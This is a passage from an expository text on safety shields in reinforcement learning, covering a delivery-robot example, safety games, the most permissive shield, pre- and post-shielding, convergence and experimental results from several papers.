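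Aminof and colleagues found this confusion in three published papers on planning algorithms, including one by two members of their own group. The abstract theory has a version of fairness that matches probability 1 for a much larger class of goals. *Defining Fairness in Reactive and Concurrent Systems* defines fairness properties as sets of runs that are "large" in a topological sense, and shows that any property a finite automaton can check on infinite runs is large exactly when it has probability 1.

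So the induced system still contains the information about which goals a policy will eventually reach. For a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP with fixed probabilities, the support alone determines whether a goal has probability 1, even if the goal is much more complicated than reaching a state. The pessimism comes from counting every infinite run as a real threat.

*Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) raises two objections to assuming fairness. First, the chance of success can stay positive on every attempt but shrink so fast that eventual success is not certain. If the robot's wheels wear down so that its chance of leaving the Corridor is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, it has about a 29% chance of never leaving. Second, designers include transitions without knowing whether they have any chance of occurring. In a safety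 model this is at worst over-cautious, because a doubtful transition to the Ledge makes the shield stricter. But if the designer assumes fairness, a doubtful transition to the Dock implies that the robot will get home, which may be false.

A compromise is to assume fairness only where there is a reason for it. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, built a planner in which the designer lists the actions whose outcomes are fair. The designer can also make an action's fairness depend on the agent taking certain other actions only finitely often. For the robot, listing "slow" would be reasonable if the delays come from slipping wheels, but not if somebody may lock the door to the Dock.

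Safety does not require the fairness assumption. Any finite run can continue as a fair one, for instance by cycling through the possible outcomes of each action. Every finite run that ends in a fall is therefore the start of some fair run, so discarding the unfair runs does not rule out any way of falling.

### Environments without fixed probabilities

In an MDP, "fast" leads to the Ledge with the same probability each time. The LTS does not require this. If a strategy allows no unsafe run, the robot is safe in every environment whose steps all belong to $T$, whatever determines the next state. The chance of landing on the Ledge may rise in winter or depend on how many trips the robot has already made. An employee may even nudge the robot whenever it moves fast. Aminof and colleagues mention obstacles and failures as cases in which probabilities are hard to estimate, change over time or are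 unavailable.

Only one half of the earlier equivalence holds here. An unsafe run implies a positive chance of harm when the probabilities are fixed and positive, but without such probabilities the transition system may contain an unsafe run that never happens, because the employee may turn out to be kind.

One can find a strategy that works in all these environments by planning for the worst of them. Gaba describes this step as forgetting the probabilities and treating the MDP as a two-player game. The robot picks an action, then an opponent who sees it picks the next state from those that $T$ permits. The robot loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. A winning state, as defined for shields, is one from which the robot can play forever without losing.

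The adversarial reading treats chance outcomes, such as a robot slipping on a floor, as if an opponent chose them. It forbids no action that a requirement of safety with probability 1 would allow. Under fixed probabilities, a policy is safe with probability 1 exactly when it has no unsafe run, which is also the condition for beating the opponent.

The same reading is almost useless for rewards. The opponent can hold the robot in the Corridor forever, so the worst-case return of "always slow" is 0, the same as for a robot that never leaves the Dock. Worst-case planning therefore cannot distinguish the two, although their expected returns in the MDP are about 33 and 0 respectively. Gaba notes more generally that a strategy adequate against an adversary may do badly against chance, and that good expected performance gives no guarantee about the worst case.

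Research on "beyond worst-case synthesis" looks for strategies that do well both in the worst case and under the model's probabilities. Gaba's problem is to keep a measure of average reward above one threshold in every run and above another with probability 1. The strategy "always slow" meets a simpler pair of requirements, since the robot does not fall in any run and returns to the Dock with probability 1.

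Interval MDPs lie between fixed probabilities and an unrestricted opponent. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) let the environment choose each probability from a given interval, and the choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. They call a model stable if no possible transition can drop to probability 0. For the Ledge, an interval from 0.01 to 0.3 meets this condition, but one from 0 to 0.3 does not. Questions about whether an event has probability 1 have the same answers in a stable model as in an ordinary MDP, while an unstable model has to be analysed as a game.

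Stability also answers the objection about worn wheels. If the chance of leaving the Corridor can vary but never falls below 0.1, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is at most $0.9^n$, which tends to 0, so the robot leaves with probability 1. If the chance can fall to 0, the environment can keep it there and the robot may never leave. A safety guarantee does not need this lower limit, because it must hold whenever the environment might give the Ledge a positive probability. The triple therefore stays in $T$ with or without the limit.

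### Abstractions that keep the numbers

Probabilistic bisimulation, which Larsen and Skou described in 1991, simplifies an MDP in almost the opposite way, by merging states and keeping the probabilities. It divides the states into classes such that, for every action, any two states in the same class have the same total probability of moving into each class. When it is used with a safety property, no class may contain both safe and unsafe states.

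Suppose the building has a left and a right corridor that both behave like the original one. "Slow" leads to the Dock with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. "Fast" leads to the Dock with probability 0.99 and to the Ledge with probability 0.01. The two corridors can form one class, and the smaller model gives the same chance of a fall as the full one. If rewards also match, it gives the same expected returns. But if "fast" in the right corridor leads to the Ledge with probability 0.03, the designer has to model the corridors separately. They can still form one class in the induced LTS, because each action has the same possible outcomes in both.

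Bisimulation is the better tool for a designer who knows the probabilities and wants a smaller model without losing anything. It helps little when the probabilities are unknown, because a difference in the third decimal place of one probability is enough to separate two states.

The "unknown MDP" of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) is the induced transition system under a different name. They define it by removing impossible transitions from an MDP and dropping the probabilities, which leaves a set of possible next states for each state and action.

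The remaining differences are small. Their model has an initial state, and every action is available in every state, so there are no dead ends. In the robot example, a designer would therefore have to decide what "retreat" does at the Dock. Aminof and colleagues use another name, the "induced nondeterministic planning domain", and add a dummy action and state where necessary so that some action is always available.

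Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues use the term "unknown MDP" for a model in which the designer knows the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. They consider this much more realistic than assuming that the exact probabilities are known, and they estimate the probabilities while the agent learns. Some of their estimates are intervals that exclude 0 for every transition in the graph, so the resulting models are stable in the sense of Bahmani and colleagues. The graph is enough to build a shield that must rule out every fall, but they also need the probabilities because their shields tolerate a limited amount of risk.

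## Computing which actions are safe

The delivery robot has only 27 strategies, so a designer could check by hand which of them rule out a fall. Larger systems have too many strategies to check this way. A system with 100 states and two enabled actions in each has $3^{100}$ strategies, a number with 48 digits. A much faster method treats the problem as a game and works backwards from the unsafe states.

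### The safety game

The game leaves out the transition probabilities. The agent picks an enabled action, an opponent picks any possible next state, and the agent loses if that state is ever unsafe. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues describe each round as a challenge (the action) followed by a response (the next state). Any state that is not winning for the agent is losing.

*Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) represents such games as graphs in which each vertex belongs to one of the players. For the robot, the agent moves at the four states and the opponent moves at the seven pairs of a state and an enabled action, so the graph has 11 vertices. It has 18 edges, seven for the agent's choices and 11 for the opponent's. Bloem and colleagues also require every vertex to have an outgoing edge, which is the same condition as the ban on dead ends.

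The game is needed because blocking only the actions that can lead directly to an unsafe state may let the agent reach a state where it has no safe action. In the Corridor, this simpler rule would allow "fast", because the Dock and the Ledge are both safe, but it would then block both actions on the Ledge. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal happens.

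### Removing states until nothing changes

The algorithm starts with the set $\phi$ of all safe states. In each round, it removes every state in which no enabled action keeps all possible next states inside the current set:

$$W_0 = \phi, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{s \in W_i \mid \exists a \in \mathcal{E}(s) : \mathrm{Post}(s, a) \subseteq W_i\}.$$

It stops when a round removes nothing. (Requiring $a$ to be enabled excludes actions that pass only because they lead nowhere.) On the robot, this takes two rounds:

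| Round | Current set | Dock | Corridor | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dock, Corridor, Ledge | "wait" and "go" pass | "slow" and "fast" pass | both actions fail, so the Ledge drops out |
| 2 | Dock, Corridor | "wait" and "go" pass | only "slow" passes | already gone |

The second round removes no states, so the winning states are the Dock and the Corridor. The shield allows "wait" and "go" at the Dock and only "slow" in the Corridor. "Fast" passed in the first round because the Ledge was still in the set, so a program must compute the final set before it decides which actions to allow.

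The algorithm always terminates, because every round except the last removes at least one state and no state comes back. In the robot example, which has three safe states, the algorithm could have taken at most four rounds.

Every state in the final set $W$ is winning. Each is safe and has an action whose possible next states all lie in $W$. Whichever of these next states the opponent chooses, the agent again has such an action, so it can stay safe forever.

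Second, every state that the algorithm removes is losing. If the algorithm removes a state in round 1, each of the state's actions has an unsafe possible next state, so the opponent can cause harm in one step. If it removes a state in round $i$, each of the state's actions has a possible next state that is unsafe or was removed earlier. The opponent picks that next state and needs at most $i - 1$ further steps. The round in which a state is removed is therefore an upper bound on the number of steps the opponent needs to force a violation from there.

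Könighofer and colleagues give an example that takes more rounds, in which a delivery drone flies on a grid between buildings. A southwest wind can turn a move north or east into a diagonal one. From the cell just west of a building, at its foot, the wind can blow the drone into the building whichever of these two moves it tries, so that cell is removed in the first round. The losing cells extend up to three steps from the building. From the farthest, a drone that keeps choosing "north" can drift diagonally until it hits the wall.

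When the algorithm stops, $W$ satisfies the equation

$$W = \{s \in \phi \mid \exists a \in \mathcal{E}(s) : \mathrm{Post}(s, a) \subseteq W\}.$$

Other sets can also satisfy the equation, including the empty set and, for the robot, the set {Dock}, because the robot can wait there forever. A rule based on {Dock} would prevent falls by never letting the robot leave. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues therefore ask for the largest set that satisfies the equation. The algorithm finds this set because it starts with every safe state and removes only those from which safety can't be guaranteed.

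### What the computation costs

A simple program rereads all the transitions in every round. With $n$ states and $m$ transitions, it may need about $n$ rounds, so the running time can grow in proportion to $n \cdot m$.

Some bookkeeping reduces this to a constant multiple of $m$. For each state, the program counts the enabled actions that have not been disqualified. When it removes a state, it looks up the transitions that lead into that state. Each of them disqualifies an action in the state where it starts, and the program lowers that state's count by 1 unless the action was already disqualified. When a count reaches 0, the program removes that state as well. The program examines each transition at most once, when it removes the state the transition leads to.

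For the robot, the program starts by removing Fallen. Three transitions lead there: "halt" from Fallen itself, and "retreat" and "stay" from the Ledge. The Ledge's count falls from 2 to 0, so the program removes the Ledge too. Two transitions lead to the Ledge: its own "stay", and "fast" from the Corridor. The Corridor's count falls from 2 to 1, and the program stops after looking at five of the eleven transitions.

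Bloem and colleagues give the same bound, time proportional to the number of edges in the game graph. An LTS with $m$ transitions gives a game graph with at most $2m$ edges, so the running time is at most linear in $m$. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the running time as the number of states times the number of actions. That equals the number of edges if every move leads to exactly one state. An LTS where actions have several outcomes can have as many as $|S|^2 \cdot |Act|$ transitions, so the number of transitions is a safer measure.

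Computing a shield for a small model takes seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds in 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states, and an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the graph doesn't help if the graph is too large to store.

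### The most permissive shield

In a winning state $s$, the shield that the algorithm produces allows

$$\sigma^*(s) = \{a \in \mathcal{E}(s) \mid \mathrm{Post}(s, a) \subseteq W\}.$$

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling define the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state. They state that it is unique and equal to the union of all shields, so it allows an action in a state whenever at least one shield does. This claim needs a proof, because an agent that follows the union may switch between shields at every step, and two plans that are each safe alone aren't always safe when mixed.

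An agent can switch between shields and remain safe, because every shield keeps it inside the set $W$ of winning states, all of which are safe. Suppose a shield allowed an action that could lead from a winning state to a losing one. No strategy keeps every run from a losing state safe, so the shield would have an unsafe run from the losing state, and therefore from the winning state too. This contradicts the definition of a shield.

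Conversely, the shield $\sigma^*$ allows every action that keeps the agent inside $W$. Therefore, in every winning state, the actions allowed by at least one shield are exactly those that keep the agent inside $W$.

Nine of the robot's 27 strategies are shields. All nine allow only "slow" in the Corridor, and there is one for each combination of the three shortlists at the Dock and the three on the Ledge. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) describes a more compact way to store the result, as a list of forbidden edges from winning to losing vertices. For the robot, that list has one entry, "fast" in the Corridor.

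A requirement that something eventually happen may have no most permissive strategy. Suppose the robot must leave the Dock at some point. "Wait once, then go" and "wait a thousand times, then go" both satisfy this. A strategy that allowed all such plans would have to allow another "wait" at every step, so it would also allow the robot to wait for ever.

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) uses this kind of argument to show that a game has a most permissive winning strategy only if it is essentially a safety game. If an infinite path stays among the winning states but still loses, the paper constructs a winning strategy for each finite beginning of that path. A strategy that included all of these would have to allow the whole losing path, so it could not be winning.

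Taking the union also fails if the shield may allow a small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two risky actions, where taking either one alone keeps the probability of harm within the permitted limit but taking both exceeds it.

### Why the shield needs no memory

The shield uses only the current state, and a record of the whole run would not let it allow more. If the robot has not fallen so far, whether it can avoid a fall from now on depends only on where it is and on which transitions are possible. The argument about leaving $W$ also applies to strategies with memory, because the opponent can still force a violation from a losing state, however much the agent remembers. Bernet and colleagues allow strategies to depend on the entire history, and the largest winning strategy in their safety games is still memoryless.

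### Where the method comes from

Control engineers faced the same problem before anyone working on learning did. According to Bloem and colleagues, Ramadge and Wonham first studied how to control a machine so that it meets its specification whatever its uncontrollable inputs are. Their original theory, now called supervisory control, dealt only with safety. Bernet and colleagues write that engineers in that field usually aim for the most permissive controller. They note that if a fault temporarily prevents one action, a permissive controller may have another available, and that a designer can refine such a controller later without starting again.

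Reinforcement learning needs the second benefit because the learner refines the strategy. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) first computed a permissive strategy, then let a learner narrow it down to one that incurs low penalties. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this method did not work with function approximation, such as neural networks, which large problems require.

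### What a shield may do in losing states

A shield has to guarantee safety only from winning states, so on the Ledge it may allow "retreat", "stay" or both. The most permissive shield is the union of all the others, so it allows both actions on the Ledge, and it allows "halt" in Fallen. Bernet and colleagues compare strategies only by the runs they allow from winning positions, so by their measure two shields that differ only on the Ledge are equally permissive.

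A real robot may still end up on the Ledge, perhaps because somebody put it there, so the designer should choose a rule for losing states. In the LTS, "retreat" can lead back to the Corridor, which is a winning state, whereas "stay" leads only to the Ledge or to Fallen. A designer could therefore allow only "retreat". This is the right choice in the robot's MDP, since retreating succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying for ever ends in a fall. The same reasoning can mislead in other systems, because the LTS does not show whether the way back has a probability of 0.8 or one in a million.

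If a system has no winning states, every strategy counts as a shield under this definition, but none protects the agent. A program should therefore check that the intended start state belongs to $W$ before anyone relies on the output. Könighofer and colleagues instead say that no shield exists if there is no safe action, and they advise lowering the safety requirement if possible.

### Rules that need memory

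So far, the safety property has been a set of safe states. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank to show how a designer can handle rules that depend on the past. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, at a rate the agent cannot control. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow. After opening or closing the valve, the agent must also keep the new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within these limits, the agent tries to save heating energy.

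The rule about the valve can't be expressed as a set of safe water levels. At 50 litres, the agent may close a valve that has been open for a minute, but not one that it opened a second ago. A strategy that depends only on the water level allows the same actions in both cases.

The designer can add the missing memory to the state with a safety automaton, a small machine that reads each observation and action, updates its own state and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. For the valve, six states are enough besides the error state. They record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The designer then forms the product of the automaton and the water-level model, in which each state combines a water level with a valve record and each step updates both. In the product, the rule is again a set of safe states,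 so the same algorithm works. The resulting shield needs no memory beyond the current product state, which includes the valve record.

With the level measured in whole litres, an open valve raises it by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1. The safe levels run from 1 to 99, so there are 6 × 99 = 594 safe combinations. The algorithm removes six of them in the first round, three in the second and none in the third.

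| Valve setting so far | Losing levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| closed for 1 second | 1 and 2 | two more seconds can drain 2 litres |
| closed for 2 seconds | 1 | one more second can drain 1 litre |
| closed for 3 seconds or more | none | the agent can open the valve |
| open for 1 second | 96 to 99 | two more seconds can add 4 litres |
| open for 2 seconds | 98 and 99 | one more second can add 2 litres |
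| open for 3 seconds or more | none | the agent can close the valve |

The shield must prevent the agent from entering these combinations. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close the valve again, so the level reaches at most 99. Opening the valve at 94 litres could make the tank overflow, so the shield forbids opening it at any level above 93. After the agent closes the valve, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the agent may reopen it, so the shield forbids closing it below 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds.

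Their game has 602 states, which matches six valve records at each of 100 levels, plus two special states into which they merge all the others. One is an error state for broken rules. The other, which they call the paradise state, stands for behaviour that the model of the tank excludes, such as a sudden loss of five litres in a second. The agent automatically wins there, because otherwise the opponent could win by making moves that the model rules out. Computing the shield took less than a second.

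The product makes the model larger, since each state of the tank appears once for every valve record. A rule requiring the agent to hold each setting for a minute would need 120 records instead of six.

### Why the shield cannot allow more

The water tank's model is coarser than an induced transition system because it includes only the tank's water level and valve. Alshiekh and colleagues require such a model to be an abstraction of the MDP. An observer function $f$ labels each state of the MDP, in this case with the water level. The model is an automaton that reads the sequence of labels and actions, and it is an abstraction of the MDP if it never rejects a sequence that the MDP can produce.

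The abstraction is conservative because it must accept every real sequence and may accept extra ones. It can have finitely many states even if the MDP has infinitely many. An LTS with the same states as the MDP meets the condition if it contains every real transition, and the induced system is the tightest such LTS.

A shield computed from a conservative abstraction is safe because the abstraction includes every real run, but it might be stricter than necessary. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls a safe shield minimally interfering if it intervenes only when the agent's action would make it impossible to guarantee safety afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have this property relative to the abstraction.

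Suppose the shield blocks an action $a$ after some run. The proof constructs a second MDP, $\mathcal{M}'$, that fits both the abstraction and the run so far. In $\mathcal{M}'$, each action leads with equal probability to every next state the abstraction permits. Every finite sequence the abstraction permits therefore has positive probability if the agent chooses the corresponding actions.

The shield blocked $a$ because the opponent could then force a violation after finitely many steps, all of which the abstraction permits. In $\mathcal{M}'$, those steps occur with positive probability whatever the learner does after $a$, so a shield that allowed $a$ would be unsafe in $\mathcal{M}'$. The abstraction and the run so far are consistent with $\mathcal{M}'$ being the real environment, so any shield that is safe for every MDP fitting the abstraction must block $a$.

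In $\mathcal{M}'$, the robot's "fast" action has a 1/2 chance of ending on the Ledge, where each action has a 1/2 chance of ending in a fall. After "fast", the robot therefore falls with probability at least 1/4, whatever it does next. With the induced system, the proof doesn't need a second MDP, because "fast" is already dangerous in the real one.

The shield is guaranteed to interfere minimally only with respect to the abstraction. Suppose a railing keeps the robot from reaching the Ledge, but the designer doesn't know about the railing and keeps the transition to the Ledge in the model. The shield then blocks "fast" even though the real robot could safely take that action. This still counts as minimal interference in the proof, because the model represents corridors with and without a railing in the same way.

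Experience alone can't show that "fast" is safe either. A thousand fast trips without a visit to the Ledge would all but rule out $\mathcal{M}'$, in which "fast" leads there half the time. But they would not rule out an MDP in which "fast" leads to the Ledge one time in a million, and the shield has to be safe in that MDP too.

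## Restricting the learner to safe actions

The shield is a strategy for the transition system, but the robot learns in the MDP. To use the shield there, the designer deletes every action that it forbids and leaves everything else unchanged. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call the result the shielded MDP. If $P$ gives the original probabilities and $\sigma$ is a shield for the induced transition system, the new probabilities are

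$$P_\sigma(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} P(s, a, s') & \text{if } a \in \sigma(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The most permissive shield removes only the action "fast" in the Corridor. "Slow" still leads to the Dock with probability 0.5, and nine of the eleven transitions remain. The probabilities need no rescaling because the shield removes whole actions, so the outcomes of each remaining action still add up to 1. Deleting only the transition from the Corridor to the Ledge would be a mistake, because the model would then treat a move that can really happen as impossible.

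The shielded MDP is itself an MDP, since a shield allows at least one enabled action in every state. A learning algorithm written for MDPs can therefore run on it.

### Why every policy is safe

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling state that every run of every policy on the shielded MDP is safe if it starts in a winning state. A policy on the shielded MDP can choose only actions that the shield allows. The original MDP and its transition system have the same runs, so every run of the policy is also a run of the transition system under the shield. By the definition of a shield, all such runs from a winning state are safe.

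This proof does not require a fixed policy. The learner may revise its policy after every step, base it on the full history or choose actions at random, and the run remains safe as long as the shield allows each action. The guarantee therefore holds from the first step of training and, as Alshiekh and colleagues put it, "regardless of how fast the learning process converges".

Without the shield, exploring in the Corridor with ε = 0.1 carries a risk of a fall of about one in ten thousand per decision. The shield allows only "slow" there, so this risk drops to 0 even if the robot always chooses at random.

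The proof doesn't use rewards either, so a designer can compute the shield before choosing the rewards and keep it when the task changes. A badly chosen reward cannot make the robot fall. Even a bonus of 1,000 for every "fast" would have no effect, because the shield blocks that action. But the shield doesn't ensure that the robot does its task, since a robot that waits at the Dock forever is also safe.

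The guarantee still covers only runs that start in a winning state, and only if $T$ contains every real transition.

### Before the learner or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of allowed actions at every step. A post-posed shield comes after the learner and replaces only the unsafe actions that the learner chooses. More recent papers call these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

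Pre-shielding matches the shielded MDP exactly. In software, the list of safe actions is usually a mask, a row of yes/no values with one entry per action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a program library that computes a shield from a model and passes the mask to the learner. The learning algorithm must accept a mask, so pre-shielding can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no masked version. Könighofer and colleagues note that masked versions exist for several algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning, which both train neural networks.

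Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that is no longer being trained. The learner needs no information about the shield. In the robot example, the learner can still choose "fast" in the Corridor, but this now has the same effect as choosing "slow".

The Corridor has only one safe action, so that action is the replacement. When several actions are safe, the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. Pranger and Könighofer suggest using a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the return it will get after taking a given action in a given state. Q-learning improves these estimates from experience.

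Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses another only if all of the ranked actions are unsafe. This keeps the executed action closer to the learner's preferences.

### Rewarding a corrected action

Suppose the robot chooses "fast", the post-shield executes "slow" instead, and the robot reaches the Dock and earns a reward of 1. The learner should credit this reward to "slow", the action the robot took. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of also updating the estimate for "fast".

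One option is to give the unsafe action a negative reward. The robot can then learn that "fast" is a bad choice without visiting the Ledge, whereas an unshielded robot has to fall before it receives any penalty. However, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The other option is to give "fast" the reward that "slow" earned. The estimates for the two actions then approach the same value, because with the shield on they have the same consequences, and the final policy may choose either. This is harmless while the shield is on, but if somebody switches it off, a robot whose policy chose "fast" would move fast on every trip and eventually fall.

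Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the executed action, because a post-shield can otherwise disrupt the link between actions and rewards. If the learner updates only "slow", its estimate for "fast" keeps its initial value. This can distort other estimates, because Q-learning takes the highest Q-value in a state as that state's value. If "fast" started at 50, the Corridor's estimated value would stay at 50 or more, although its true value under the shield is about 33. The program should therefore ignore forbidden actions when it takes this maximum.

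A pre-shield also has to stay on. A robot that could never choose "fast" has learned nothing about it, so nothing in its policy keeps it from choosing "fast" once that action becomes available.

### Convergence

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that adding a shield preserves any convergence guarantee the learning algorithm already has. They treat the environment and the shield together as one larger MDP, in which each state records the state of both, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one.

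The argument has three conditions:

- The algorithm must converge without a shield. Q-learning with a table does so under standard assumptions, including that it keeps trying every available action in every state. Learners that use neural networks generally have no such guarantee to preserve.
- The shield's behaviour must not change over time. If the learner submits only unsafe actions, the shield may choose the replacement at random, but always with the same probabilities for the same state and ranking.
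- The learner must see the state of the shield if the shield has a memory. For the water tank, this means that the learner needs the valve record as well as the water level.

For the delivery robot, the last condition holds automatically, because its shield depends only on the robot's current state.

Replacing an unsafe action with the safe action that has the highest Q-value violates the constant-behaviour condition, because Q-values change during training. The learner may still converge, but showing this requires a separate argument. If the learner updates Q-values only for executed actions and excludes forbidden actions when estimating a state's value, it behaves much like a Q-learner with a pre-shield, for which the usual convergence proof works.

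In winning states, the most permissive shield removes only actions that every policy that is safe with probability 1 must avoid. The best policy that the learner can converge to under this shield is therefore also the best of all policies that are safe with probability 1. A stricter shield can also remove actions that this policy needs, leaving the learner with a worse one.

### What the robot gives up

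The robot's best safe policy is "always go, always slow". A round trip takes three steps on average, so the shielded robot completes about 0.33 deliveries a step. A robot that always goes fast and retreats from the Ledge completes about 0.49 deliveries a step while it is still upright. The shield therefore reduces the robot's delivery rate by about a third.

How much this matters depends on how long the robot has to work:

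| Measure | Shielded robot | Robot that always hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per step before any fall | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Expected discounted return ($\gamma = 0.99$) | about 33 | about 45 |
| Average number of steps before a fall | no fall | about 1,000 |
| Average number of deliveries before a fall | no limit | 495 |

The hurrying robot is ahead at first, but it becomes more and more likely to have fallen. After about 850 steps, both robots have the same expected number of deliveries, roughly 283, and from then on the shielded robot is ahead. The discounted return favours hurrying because, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery 850 steps in the future counts for only about 0.0002 of one now.

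This comparison assumes that a fallen robot stays where it is. If somebody puts it back on the Dock straight away, hurrying keeps most of its advantage in deliveries, and the designer has to weigh that advantage against the harm done by the falls. On the polished floor, the shield causes no loss, because going slow has the higher expected return anyway.

### The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues

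None of the proofs establishes how many training steps a shielded learner needs. Removing bad actions leaves the learner fewer to try, but it also removes experience from which the learner might have generalised. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how shielding affects training time.

Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first well-known tests, all in simulation. The version that Alshiekh and colleagues published at a conference in 2018 uses only post-shields and has these experiments:

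| Task | Learner | Episodes plotted | Reported effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits coloured regions in order on a 9 × 9 grid | Q-learning with a table | 100 | Faster learning, no negative rewards |
| Similar task on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | Q-learning with a table | 100 | Best path found in one of four shielded set-ups |
| Car drives clockwise round a block | Deep Q-network | 150 | Faster learning, no crashes |
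| Water tank, with energy use to minimise | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | 1,000 | Same optimum, reached much sooner |
| Pacman visits every field of an 18 × 5 maze while avoiding a ghost | Approximate Q-learning | 150 | Maze cleared from the first episode |

In the car experiment, the track measured 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Eight sensors reported any wall less than 60 pixels away, which gave the shield enough information to keep the car from crashing.

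The four shielded set-ups on the larger grid differed in whether the learner submitted one action or a ranking of three, and in whether it was punished for corrected actions. Only the learner that ranked three actions and was not punished found the best path. In theory, punishment should not change which path is best, because the safe replacement is always available without a penalty. The other learners had therefore not reached the best policy within the 100 episodes, which is compatible with a proof that they converge eventually.

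In the grid worlds, some of the faster learning may also come from extra updates rather than from avoiding unsafe states. Whenever the shield corrects an action, the learner can update its estimates for both the rejected action and the executed one. With a ranking of three actions, it can make up to four updates in a single step.

The longer version replaces the Pacman experiment with one on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The learner received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations but did not change the learner's performance.

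The conference paper reports better learning in all of its domains, while the longer version reports that shielded agents did at least as well in all cases and better in most. Neither states how many training runs its curves are based on, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in speed is due to chance.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments average results over several runs, and in most of them shields also speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone flew nearby. They computed a zero-risk pre-shield, assuming that the second drone was trying to collide with the first. Over five runs, the shielded learner had no collisions and converged much faster than the unshielded learner, which reached a similar reward only after many collisions.

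Pranger and Könighofer used a similar task, in which an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. It soon learned to reach the goal with a zero-risk shield, but without one it never learned to evade the adversary, and its average reward over five runs stayed low.

An agent can also fail by becoming too cautious. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with and without a shield to cross a frozen lake with holes, where each move had a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. The unshielded agent stayed near the start and never learned to cross. The shielded agent learned to cross, although its shield allowed a small risk of falling.

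Shields can also help when a learner has only a fixed set of past data and cannot explore. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results with shields when data are scarce. With enough data, shielded and unshielded methods tend to converge similarly. This fits the drone experiment, where the shield mainly sped up learning. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling also report better policies for the same amount of training in their experiments with several agents.

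The clearest measured loss comes from the second drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues. A drone had to fly past buildings in a wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. The experiment compared training without a shield to training with shields that allowed a risk of 0, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to take a long way round, which lowered its final reward. This is the same kind of loss as the delivery robot's in the Corridor. The other two shields let the drone fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and got a higher reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

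Shielding sped up learning in most of these experiments, made little difference in Seaquest and lowered the final reward in the windy drone task. The evidence is still narrow, because Bettina Könighofer co-wrote most of the papers and most of the tasks are small simulations for which the researchers could build a good model. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning, particularly when a post-shield keeps changing the learner's actions.

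Even the proved safety guarantee holds in practice only if the model is accurate. Rieder and colleagues also trained a car on a simulated three-lane highway, with a zero-risk shield meant to keep it at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The car still crashed a few times during shielded training because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

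## Coarser transition systems for continuous, multi-agent and partly observed problems

The delivery robot's induced transition system has four states, but a real robot can stand at any point on the floor and move at any speed up to its maximum. An MDP that describes this has infinitely many states, and so does its induced transition system. Finite systems with many variables can also be too large to store. In both cases, the usual remedy is to group the states and compute the shield from a smaller transition system with one state per group.

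The smaller system has a transition from group $C$ to group $C'$ under action $a$ if $a$ can take at least one member of $C$ to at least one member of $C'$. A group counts as safe only if all its members are safe.

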